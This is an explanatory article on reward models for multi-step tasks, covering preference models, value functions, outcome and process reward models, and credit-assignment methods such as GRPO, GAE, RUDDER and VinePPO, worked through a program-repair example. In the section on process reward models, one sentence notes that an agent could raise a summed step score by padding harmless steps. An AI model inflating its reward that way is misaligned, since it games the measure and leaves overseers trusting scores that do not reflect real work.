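# Reward models for sequential decision-making

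## What is a reward model for a sequence of decisions?

A reward model is a trained model, usually a neural network, that takes in some behaviour and outputs a number for how good it is. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. In chess, a programmer can define the reward exactly by whether the game is won, drawn or lost. The helpfulness of an answer is much harder to put into a formula, so developers train a reward model to supply the number. They use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and to choose among several outputs of a model that has finished training.

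A reward model for a sequence of decisions scores the steps of a trajectory, which is the whole sequence of situations and actions from the start of a task to its end. The most familiar reward models score one finished response to one request, but many tasks require a series of actions. An agent that repairs software, for example, takes dozens of actions, and each one changes the situation in which it takes the next.

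### One response, one number

OpenAI set out the usual way of judging single responses in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper. Hired labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Every pair in a ranking became one comparison, so nine responses gave 36. The team then took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed its last layer and trained it to turn a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a single number, $r(x,y)$.

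The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links these numbers to people's choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when $y_1$ scores 1 higher, and about 0.88 when it scores 2 higher. Training minimises $-\log P$ over all the comparisons, which makes the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the model. The same formula works for choices between whole trajectories.

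This formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so a single score means nothing by itself. The InstructGPT team therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstration answers averaged 0. The scores also reflect disagreement among the labellers, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose choices were not in their training data about 70% of the time.

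When the language model trains against these scores, it receives a prompt, writes a response and receives a score, and the episode ends. The InstructGPT paper calls this a bandit environment, after the slot machine, which gives one payout per pull. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same set-up as a degenerate decision process with a horizon of 1. The prompt is the only state in which the model decides anything, and the complete response is the action, so there is no later state in which an early choice could help or do damage. In an example from *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a user asks whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store, and the model's entire evasive answer counts as one action.

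Treating a language model's whole response as one action, known as the bandit view, is a modelling choice, because the model writes the response one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both this view and the token view, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a single reward arrives at the end. The bandit view is simpler, and it loses little as long as the situation changes only by the addition of text, because there is then no need to learn how the environment will react. InstructGPT combined the two views by scoring whole responses with its reward model and penalizing drift from the starting model at every token.

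### States, actions and what follows from them

The standard mathematical description of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents it as a loop. At time $t$ an agent receives a state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. The environment, meaning everything the agent cannot change at will, responds with a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. An MDP consists of:

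- a set of states, the situations in which the agent takes decisions
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$
- a reward for each step, always a single number
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

"Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Written reasoning meets this condition if the state is the whole text so far. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) treats reasoning as an especially simple MDP, with deterministic transitions and a reward that is zero except at the outcome. Software agents and robots fit this model less well, because the same command can return different results on different days and an agent often sees only part of the system it is changing.

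The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} R_i$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the task. The next reward counts in full, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. Only the next reward counts when $\gamma = 0$, while all rewards count equally when $\gamma = 1$, which works for tasks that end. The choice of $\gamma$ matters more in longer tasks. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives with the fiftieth action adds less than 1% of its size to the return from the start, so a designer whose only reward comes at the end has good reason to keep $\gamma$ at or very near 1.

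What return to expect depends on how the agent behaves. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state; for a language model, the policy is the model itself. Three quantities then describe what lies ahead of an agent that is in state $s$ at time $t$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s, a]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

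$V$ is the value of a state, the expected return if the policy continues from there. $Q$ is the action value, the expected return if the next action is $a$ and the policy chooses every later one. $A$ is the advantage, or how much better $a$ is than the policy's average action in the same state. Because $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ weighted by how often the policy picks each action, the advantages in any state average to zero under the same weights. If one action the policy might take has a positive advantage, another has a negative one.

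The Bellman equation connects the value of a state with the value of the state that comes next:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s]$$

In words, a state is worth the next reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the agent lands, both averaged over what might happen.

The value of a state depends on the policy being followed. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a hole of golf in which each stroke gives a reward of −1. For a player who only putts, the tee has a value of −6, because the ball takes six putts to reach the hole. The tee has a higher value for a player who can also use a driver, even though the course and the scoring are the same.

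### A program repair in four actions

The following sections use one example. A language-model agent has to fix a faulty program. It reads the right file, makes a bad edit, notices and fixes the mistake, and submits the result. A verifier, here a test suite that checks the final program, gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The program passes, so it receives a 1.

| Point in the trajectory | Reward at this step | Chance of success from here |
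|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | 0.5 |
| After reading the right file | 0 | 0.8 |
| After the bad edit | 0 | 0.2 |
| After noticing and repairing the edit | 0 | 0.9 |
| After submitting | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are invented. A chance of 0.8 after the first action means that if the same policy continued many times from that state, 80% of these sampled continuations, called rollouts, would pass the test. With $\gamma = 1$ and a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end, the expected return from a state equals the probability of success, so every entry in the right-hand column except the last is the value of a state. The last entry is 1 because success is already certain, but a finished task has a value of zero by convention, since no reward remains to be earned.

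### Reward, value and reward model

The table separates rewards from values, which discussions of reward models often confuse. A reward is what the agent earns at a step (here 0, 0, 0 and 1). A value is what the agent can expect to earn from a state onwards (0.5 at the start, then 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9). Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing the two first among practical pitfalls.

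A state's value can be higher or lower than the immediate reward for leaving it. Sutton and Barto give the example of an agent moving at random on a small grid, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Leaving one special square earns 10, but the square's value is only 8.8 because the agent lands near the edge, where it tends to bump into the wall and lose points. Leaving another special square earns 5, but its value is 5.3 because the agent lands where it can expect to gain more points than it loses.

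The reward defines the task, while the value depends on the reward, the environment and the policy. If the repair agent becomes more skilled, its chance of success after a bad edit rises, but the reward for a working program is still 1. This is why Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces. A capture may well improve the position, and a value function can reflect that, but a program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

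A reward model is a learned estimate of either a reward or a value. A preference model of the InstructGPT kind estimates a reward for a complete response, and nothing in its training makes its output meaningful before the response is complete. Nikulkov (2026) tested the effect of this on seven base models in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. Given complete responses, standard preference models picked the one people preferred 84 to 94% of the time. Given only the first half of each response, they did so 48 to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

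Nikulkov then added two terms to the training loss. One pulls every intermediate score towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the score at the next token. Accuracy on half-responses rose to between 58 and 89%, while accuracy on complete responses hardly moved. The aim of both terms is an intermediate score that satisfies

$$r(x, y_{0..k}) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{0..k}]$$

where $y_{0..k}$ is the response up to token $k$. This is the definition of a value for a task whose only reward comes at the end, so one network can act as a reward model at the last token and a value function before it. In one demonstration the prompt asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response had 10 where 8 belonged. The retrained model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as the later ones came out right. The match is only approximate, as Nikulkov's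 own checks found, and it improves as more of the response becomes available.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a small test with more favorable results for ordinary preference models. On 50 prompts, the correlation between one such model's scores for partial responses and its scores for the complete responses was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third. Part of this rise is automatic, because each further block makes the partial text more like the complete one. The test also measured agreement with the model's own final scores, not whether the model picked the responses that people preferred. The correlation of 0.51 suggests that early scores can carry some information, but it does not make them values.

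### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a learned model that scores a complete trajectory or its final answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) writes this score as $r = R_\theta(p, \tau)$, where $p$ is the problem, $\tau$ is the whole reasoning trajectory and $\theta$ denotes the model's learned parameters. The score may represent correctness, human preference or some other measure of quality. An ORM that predicts correctness can misjudge a result that a verifier would check directly.

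A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a common design for written solutions. The developers insert a special marker after every step, and the model outputs a score at each marker. Since the model reads from left to right, the score after step $t$ depends only on the problem and the first $t$ steps. It can therefore judge a solution that is still unfinished, which is useful to a system deciding how to continue. The paper defines the quantity behind the score as

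$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_{\le t})$$

where $x$ is the problem and $s_{\le t}$ the steps so far. Despite its name, a process reward model of this kind estimates a value. Other PRMs judge whether the step itself is correct, which is a different quantity and can give a different number.

This ambiguity matters when step scores are added together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also defines a step's score as the probability of a correct final answer, then scores the whole solution by a discounted sum of the step scores. Without the discount, the program repair would score 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9, which is neither a probability nor the return of 1. An agent could also raise this total by adding harmless steps before submitting. Rewards are meant to be summed, but each value already includes the rewards expected later, so a sum of values counts the same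 final success several times.

*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) describes an outcome reward as a process reward whose intermediate rewards are all zero. This is true of rewards, since the test in the example gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, but not of values. A process reward model (PRM) that estimated the chance of success perfectly would output 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 1 on the same trajectory.

### What counts as a step

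The theory allows steps of any size. Sutton and Barto describe time steps as any successive stages of deciding and acting, from setting the voltages on a robot's motors to deciding to go to graduate school. A reward model may score every token, every line of reasoning or every frame of a robot's video. For an agent with tools, the natural unit is often the turn, which is one complete output from the agent followed by whatever the environment returns.

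These units differ greatly in scale. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out how much each action contributed to the outcome), reports that a solution to a school-level mathematics problem typically takes about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from a 2025 competition. It also describes a set-up for repairing real software in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens a turn. A token-level model would have to score every token in such a trajectory, though most of them change nothing of substance. Nikulkov suggests grouping token scores into sentences or steps because the individual scores may be too noisy to use.

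Large steps have a drawback too, because a PRM can locate a mistake only if a step boundary falls between the mistake and its correction. In the repair example, each of the agent's four actions is a step. If a designer merged the bad edit and its repair into one step, the chance of success would go straight from 0.8 to 0.9, and the scores would no longer show the dip to 0.2.

An outcome score is a single number for the whole trajectory, which it doesn't divide into steps. The test gives the repaired program 1, and so would an ORM that judged the final program perfectly. An agent that read the right file, edited it correctly the first time and submitted would also get 1, so training on this score alone can't distinguish that trajectory from the one with the bad edit.

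## Why does credit have to be divided among the steps?

A program that wins a game of chess has made many decisions, and the win does not show which of them were good. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, asked how a learning machine should divide the credit for such a success among its decisions, and named this the credit-assignment problem. If a task takes a million decisions, the machine could give each one a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this would work only where the decisions were largely independent, and that machines with such independent decisions were weak problem solvers.

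Minsky pointed to an early program by Friedberg that learned to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. Whenever one of these programs succeeded, each of its instructions became more likely to appear again. The system learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this partly to credit assignment. An instruction is useful only alongside certain others, so the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together.

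### One outcome for every action

Much of the reinforcement learning behind today's language models still begins with a single outcome. The usual tool is the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change a policy's parameters $\theta$ so that the expected return rises:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action $A_t$ more probable in state $S_t$. Assigning credit means choosing the weight $\Psi_t$, which sets how far to move in that direction. A negative weight makes the action less probable.

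Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list several weights that all give the same gradient on average, including the total return, the rewards that come after the action, those rewards minus a baseline, and the advantage. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, so an equal push on every action cancels out. The weights vary by different amounts from one trajectory to the next, and the advantage has almost the lowest variance. The true advantage is unknown, so it has to be estimated.

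Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses a very simple estimate. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and response $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Every token of the response then receives the same $a_i$ as its weight. If all the responses pass, or all fail, the numerator is zero and the group teaches the model nothing about the task. The method needs no second network to estimate values, and it works: *DeepSeekMath* reports that this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on school-level word problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories.

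The program repair from the previous section shows how crude it is to give every action in a trajectory the same score. Suppose half of the group's attempts pass the test, so the baseline is 0.5. The successful trajectory scores 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and all four of its actions receive that score. (GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, and so double every score; this example omits that step.) The actions' advantages, which are the changes they make in the chance of success, are quite different from these scores.

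| Action | Equal credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the right file | +0.5 | 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 |
| Making the bad edit | +0.5 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |
| Noticing and repairing it | +0.5 | 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7 |
| Submitting | +0.5 | 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 |

The advantages divide the same surplus of +0.5 among the actions. They add up to this because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving the final 1 minus the initial 0.5. If every action received equal credit, training on this trajectory would make the bad edit more probable.

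### Averaging works, but slowly

Averaging over other trajectories corrects the mistake. The agent passes the test only 20% of the time after the bad edit, so in 100 trajectories that contain the edit, it receives +0.5 about 20 times and −0.5 about 80 times, for an average of −0.3. The average over all the actions the agent might take at that point is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. The difference between the two averages is −0.6, which equals the bad edit's advantage. Equal credit is therefore right in the long run, but it takes many trajectories to get there.

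The number of trajectories needed to estimate one step's effect from the total return grows with the number of steps. Suppose each of $T$ steps adds an independent random amount with variance $\sigma^2$ to the return, so the return has variance $T\sigma^2$. After $n$ trajectories, the average return has a standard error of $\sqrt{T\sigma^2/n}$, while the average of one step's own reward has a standard error of $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$. Estimating a step's effect from the total therefore takes about $T$ times as many trajectories as observing that step's reward directly.

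The noise in a pass-or-fail return is bounded, but longer trajectories still make each step's effect harder to measure. Changes in value along a trajectory are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the variance of the outcome, which is 0.25 when half of all attempts pass. If that variance is spread evenly over 64 steps, each step typically changes the value by about 0.06, while the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise is eight times the effect, so averaging it down to the size of the effect takes 64 trajectories. (A later section covers formal results on how many trajectories are needed.) The methods that follow are all meant to reduce the noise in the weight given to each step.

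### Learning from the next prediction

One way to avoid waiting for the outcome is to learn a value function and watch how its predictions change. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Minsky discussed in 1961, already did something similar: it compared its evaluation of a position with what it found by looking several moves ahead, and learned from the difference at every move. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, makes this a general rule. After each step it computes an error

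$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

and moves $V(S_t)$ a small way in the direction of $\delta_t$. If $V$ is correct, $\delta_t$ is also an unbiased estimate of the advantage. At the bad edit it is 0 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, whether or not the agent later recovers.

The main weakness of TD learning is bias, because each prediction learns from another prediction that may be wrong. Information about a reward at the end of a task also has to pass back through the earlier states. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the number of steps the reward is delayed. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, avoids this bias by averaging complete returns, but its estimates are noisier.

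TD learning also depends on the state containing everything relevant. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes a small task in which the first choice decides the final reward, but the states in between look the same whichever choice the agent made. A value function therefore assigns these states the average of the good and bad endings, and TD learning from those values fails to credit the first choice. A software agent can face the same problem when an early command changes something that no later output shows.

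### Generalized advantage estimation

Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues developed for training simulated robots to walk, combines TD errors from the current step and all later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the current error, so it has little noise but the full bias of the value function. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate values cancel and the estimate is the actual discounted return minus $V(S_t)$. Errors in $V$ then add no bias to the gradient, but the estimate includes all the randomness of the later steps. Settings in between accept some bias in exchange for less variance.

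With correct values and $\gamma = 1$, the bad edit receives −0.6 at $\lambda = 0$ and −0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = −0.225 at $\lambda = 0.5$. At $\lambda = 1$ it receives 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, because it now gets full credit for the successful repair. The sign changes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.77. Above that, training on this trajectory makes the agent more likely to repeat the bad edit, even with a perfect value function, and only other trajectories can correct this.

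A low $\lambda$ is safe only if the value function is good. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance, since more data reduces variance, while a biased method may settle on a poor policy however much data it gets. In their experiments, the best $\lambda$ was still much lower than the best $\gamma$. They explain that $\gamma < 1$ biases the gradient even when the value function is perfect, while $\lambda < 1$ biases it only when the value function is inaccurate.

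### Redistributing the return

A value function must predict the return from the current state alone. The method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, RUDDER, instead trains a recurrent network, which carries a memory as it reads, on complete trajectories. After every step the network predicts the final return, and the change in its prediction becomes that step's new reward. In the ideal case the expected new reward is a difference of successive action values:

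$$\mathbb{E}[R'_{t+1}] = Q(S_t, A_t) - Q(S_{t-1}, A_{t-1})$$

In the repair example, the new rewards would be 0.8, −0.6, 0.7 and 0.1, which add up to the original return of 1. The first is 0.8, not 0.3, because there is no earlier action value to subtract. When the network's predictions are imperfect, a correction at the end keeps every trajectory's return unchanged, so the best policies stay the best. If the redistribution is ideal, no reward is delayed, and comparing the actions in a state only requires averaging the reward that immediately follows each one.

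In one test of RUDDER, an agent on a grid with a time bomb could run away at once and collect small rewards, or walk to the bomb, with a small penalty per move, for an even chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end. RUDDER learned the better plan faster than TD learning, Monte Carlo estimation and tree search, and its lead over TD learning grew exponentially with the delay. The gains on 52 Atari video games were smaller. RUDDER beat the baseline's final score on 29 games and fell short on 23, with the clearest improvements on four games that the researchers had picked for their delayed rewards. In the bowling game, the network moved the reward from the end to the actions that steered the ball.

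This method's weak point is the network that predicts the return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that it takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and can create spurious rewards. If its prediction jumps without good reason, some action gets credit it did not earn. Later methods change how the return is split. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that fits step rewards directly so that their sum matches the return, and another that gives every step the same share, as in Minsky's example of a millionth each. A third fits the return using random subsets of the steps, as a compromise between the two.

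### Reasoning back from the outcome

Generalized advantage estimation gives less weight to later errors simply because they are later, and the delay is often a poor guide to what caused what. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed comparing two probabilities instead. One is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the chance that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The other is $h(a \mid s, z)$, the chance that it took $a$ given that the return turned out to be $z$. The advantage is then the average, over trajectories that take $a$, of

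$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, z)}\right) z$$

If the outcome is just as likely after any other action, the two probabilities are equal and the credit is zero. Suppose the repair agent makes the bad edit 10% of the time. Success is a quarter as likely after this edit as on average (0.2 against 0.8), so only 2.5% of successful trajectories contain it. In each of those, the edit's credit is (1 − 0.1/0.025) × 1 = −3. In failed trajectories the credit is zero because the return is zero. Since 20% of the trajectories with the bad edit succeed, its average credit is 0.2 × −3 = −0.6, which is the correct advantage. A lucky success therefore counts against the bad edit, whereas equal credit would reward it.

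The credit is only as good as the estimate of $h$, which is difficult to learn. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the idea on three toy problems and left larger ones to future research. When the rewards were noisy, the version above did no better than an ordinary policy gradient on the task with identical-looking states, because $h$ then had to account for the noise in the return. Another version estimates how likely each action is to have led to a particular later state. That version is useless for a language model whose state is the whole text so far. Every later state contains the earlier action word for word, so the action is always certain, and the method reduces to equal credit for the rewards that follow.

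A later method, COCOA, avoids this by considering the rewarding event instead of the full state in which it happened. According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), this reduces such spurious credit. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) counts it as desirable for credits to add up to the return minus a baseline. The advantages in the repair example do, since they add up to 1 − 0.5, but COCOA's credits don't have to. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) adapts hindsight probabilities to language agents whose tasks end in success or failure.

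### Sampling continuations

Written reasoning offers a more direct way to find a state's value. Because the state is just text, a developer can feed the model an unfinished solution, let it continue several times and count how often it succeeds. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, built this into proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient algorithm that normally relies on a learned value network, or critic. They replaced the critic's estimate with

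$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

where $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ are continuations that the current model samples from state $s_t$, and $R(\eta_k)$ is the return of each. The advantage of a reasoning step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, plus any reward for the step itself, and all the tokens of the step share this number.

The researchers usually set $K = 9$. In the repair example, with nine continuations from just before the bad edit and nine from just after it, the drop of 0.6 would be about three times its sampling error. The gain of 0.1 from submitting would be no larger than its error. Such estimates can reveal big mistakes but not small differences. Missing the small differences may matter little in practice, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success.

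VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy of all the methods compared, including PPO and GRPO, with both models (1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters) and on both datasets (school-level and competition mathematics). Its sampling made each round of training up to five times slower for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one. Even so, the small model matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time and a ninth of the training steps, and the large model did so in about two-thirds of the time and just over a third of the steps. Because VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values, this is good evidence that better credit assignment caused the improvement, at least for short solutions and small models.

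The researchers also checked why the critic did worse. They used 256 continuations from each state to closely approximate its true value, then had the critic choose the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, it did little better than chance, even though it explained 70 to 90% of the variance in returns, a standard measure of fit that had suggested it was well trained. A critic can evidently learn which problems are easy without learning which step to take, and only knowing which step to take helps to assign credit within a solution. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while the sampled estimates became more accurate.

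The method needs more computation as the number of steps rises. Nine continuations from each state of a 64-turn trajectory would mean 576 extra runs, many of them dozens of turns long. The method also needs a way to return to an earlier state. Zhang points out that feeding text back to a model doesn't restore the exact internal state it had while writing, which can add noise to the estimates, and that it doesn't restore files, web pages or anything else outside the model. Agents that use tools therefore need other methods, which a later section describes.

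### Step credit inside GRPO

GRPO succeeds with equal credit across steps, which is surprising if sampled continuations help so much. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that GRPO already contains a version of the same idea. When several responses in a group begin with identical text, they are in effect sampled continuations of that text. The gradient for a shared token points in the same direction in each response, so the responses' weights add up.

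Suppose five of ten attempts at the repair pass. Five of the ten also make the same bad edit after the same opening, and only one of those passes. The shared tokens of the edit receive +0.5 once and −0.5 four times, a total of −1.5. The total would be the same if each copy of the edit were scored by the success rate of the five attempts containing it (0.2) minus the success rate of the whole group (0.5). Sullivan and Koller prove in general that GRPO with outcome rewards has the same training objective as a method that scores each shared stretch of text by the average outcome of the responses containing it.

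With enough overlapping attempts, the four actions in the successful repair would get +0.3, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.5, so the bad edit's number is now correctly negative. These numbers still differ from the advantages because GRPO subtracts the average for the whole group, while an advantage subtracts the value of the state just before the action. This difference is the same for every action in a given state, so it adds noise only until the group contains enough of the alternative actions for it to cancel out.

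The proof assumes that the loss averages over all the tokens in the group, as common software now does, and not within each response first, as in the original GRPO. It also assumes that the model makes only one update per batch of responses. The result is an identity, so it adds no information beyond what the outcomes already contain. The amount of step credit depends on how much text the responses share.

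Sullivan and Koller measured the overlap between responses in the same group while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With six responses per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap, and with 36 per group none did. However, two responses count as overlapping even if they share only their first word. The share of each response that lies in a common opening is more informative, and it rose sharply as the model's accuracy levelled off. Responses therefore overlap least early in training, when the model has the most to learn.

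GRPO pushes harder on a stretch of text the more responses it appears in, so if most responses with a certain opening fail, GRPO can suppress that opening even when it leads to the best answer in the group. Dividing each push by the number of responses that share the text raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 48% to 56% in one setting and from 54% to 57% in another. A second small model gained in one setting and lost slightly in the other. The correction also makes the sample a biased estimate of the policy gradient, because an unbiased estimate has to count common text more often.

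The hidden step credit is strongest when groups are large and their responses share a long opening. Long agent trajectories are harder because a single different word in a command or a tool's reply ends the overlap, and every token after that gets only the score of the final outcome.

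## What does the score of a step measure?

Developers have trained process reward models (PRMs) to predict several different things. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines correctness, plausibility and progress in one definition of what a PRM predicts, although these are different quantities. A score that is useful for finding errors can do harm as a training reward.

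### Correctness, value and progress

A step score can measure whether the step itself is right, how likely the task is to succeed after it, or how much the step changed that likelihood. The program repair from the earlier sections gets a different score under each measure.

| Action | Correctness | Value after the action | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the right file | 1 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Making the bad edit | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
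| Noticing and repairing it | 1 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Submitting | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |

The progress scores are the advantages from the previous section.

Correctness can be defined in two ways. The table judges each action by itself, so the repair counts as correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead labels each step by whether the whole solution up to that point is correct, on the grounds that later steps inherit an error. Under this definition, a solution can go from correct to wrong but never back, so the repair would score 1, 0, 0, 0. That suits a mathematical proof with a false line in it, but not an agent that notices a bad edit and undoes it.

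A step can score well on one measure and badly on another. Restating the question is correct but makes no progress, because it does not change the value. A correct line of algebra near the end of a solution that will almost certainly fail has a value close to zero.

Researchers disagree about what a PRM should measure. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) argues that it should judge whether the current step is correct, and that a model trained to predict future success is really a value model. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) argues that step scores exist to produce more correct final answers, and that a language model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. Much of this disagreement is about whether the scores are meant to find the wrong line in a proof or to train a model by encouraging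 whatever helps it succeed.

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba trained one PRM on 860,000 samples labelled by how often sampled continuations succeeded, and another on 264,000 samples in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. When the PRMs were used to pick the best of eight solutions, the one trained on continuations did slightly better, with an average accuracy of 65.9% against 64.9%, but neither beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which got 66.2%. When they were used to find the first wrong step in a solution, the PRM trained on human labels did much better, scoring 56.5 against 40.1 on a scale to 100 that balances finding errors against accepting solutions without errors. This suggests that a model can learn to predict success without learning to recognize mistakes.

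### Combining the scores of a solution

To choose between complete solutions, a system has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. The common rules for doing this give very different results for the repaired program, which passed its test.

| Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Value (0.8, 0.2, 0.9, 1) | 0.2 | 0.144 | 1 | 2.9 |
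| Progress (+0.3, −0.6, +0.7, +0.1) | −0.6 | −0.013 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

The product makes sense for correctness. By the rules of probability,

$$P(\text{all } T \text{ steps correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ correct} \mid \text{all earlier steps correct})$$

so if a PRM estimates the probabilities on the right, their product estimates the chance that the whole solution is free of errors. The minimum looks only at the weakest step. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) adopts it because one error invalidates a proof, even though the plain average did slightly better in its tests. Both rules condemn the program repair. They answer the question of whether the agent ever made a mistake, and a run that recovered and succeeded fails that test.

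Multiplying values counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, because the value after the bad edit already allows for everything that might happen later, including the repair. The result of 0.144 therefore isn't the probability of anything. The last value is the natural choice because it takes in the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues tested several PRMs and found that selecting answers by the last score worked better when the training labels came from continuations, while the product and the minimum worked better when the labels came from people or a language model judge.

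Later work has followed this division. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last score for Skywork's released PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and the minimum for Alibaba's Qwen PRM, which locates the first error. The choice doesn't always matter much. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares the last score with the product on solutions from three language models, and the average accuracies differ by at most one percentage point.

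Averaging the correctness scores of steps can give a wrong solution a high score. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), wrong solutions often contain many correct steps before the first decisive error. A ten-step solution with one decisive error can therefore average 0.9. Summing the scores is worse, because a long wrong solution can outscore a short right one.

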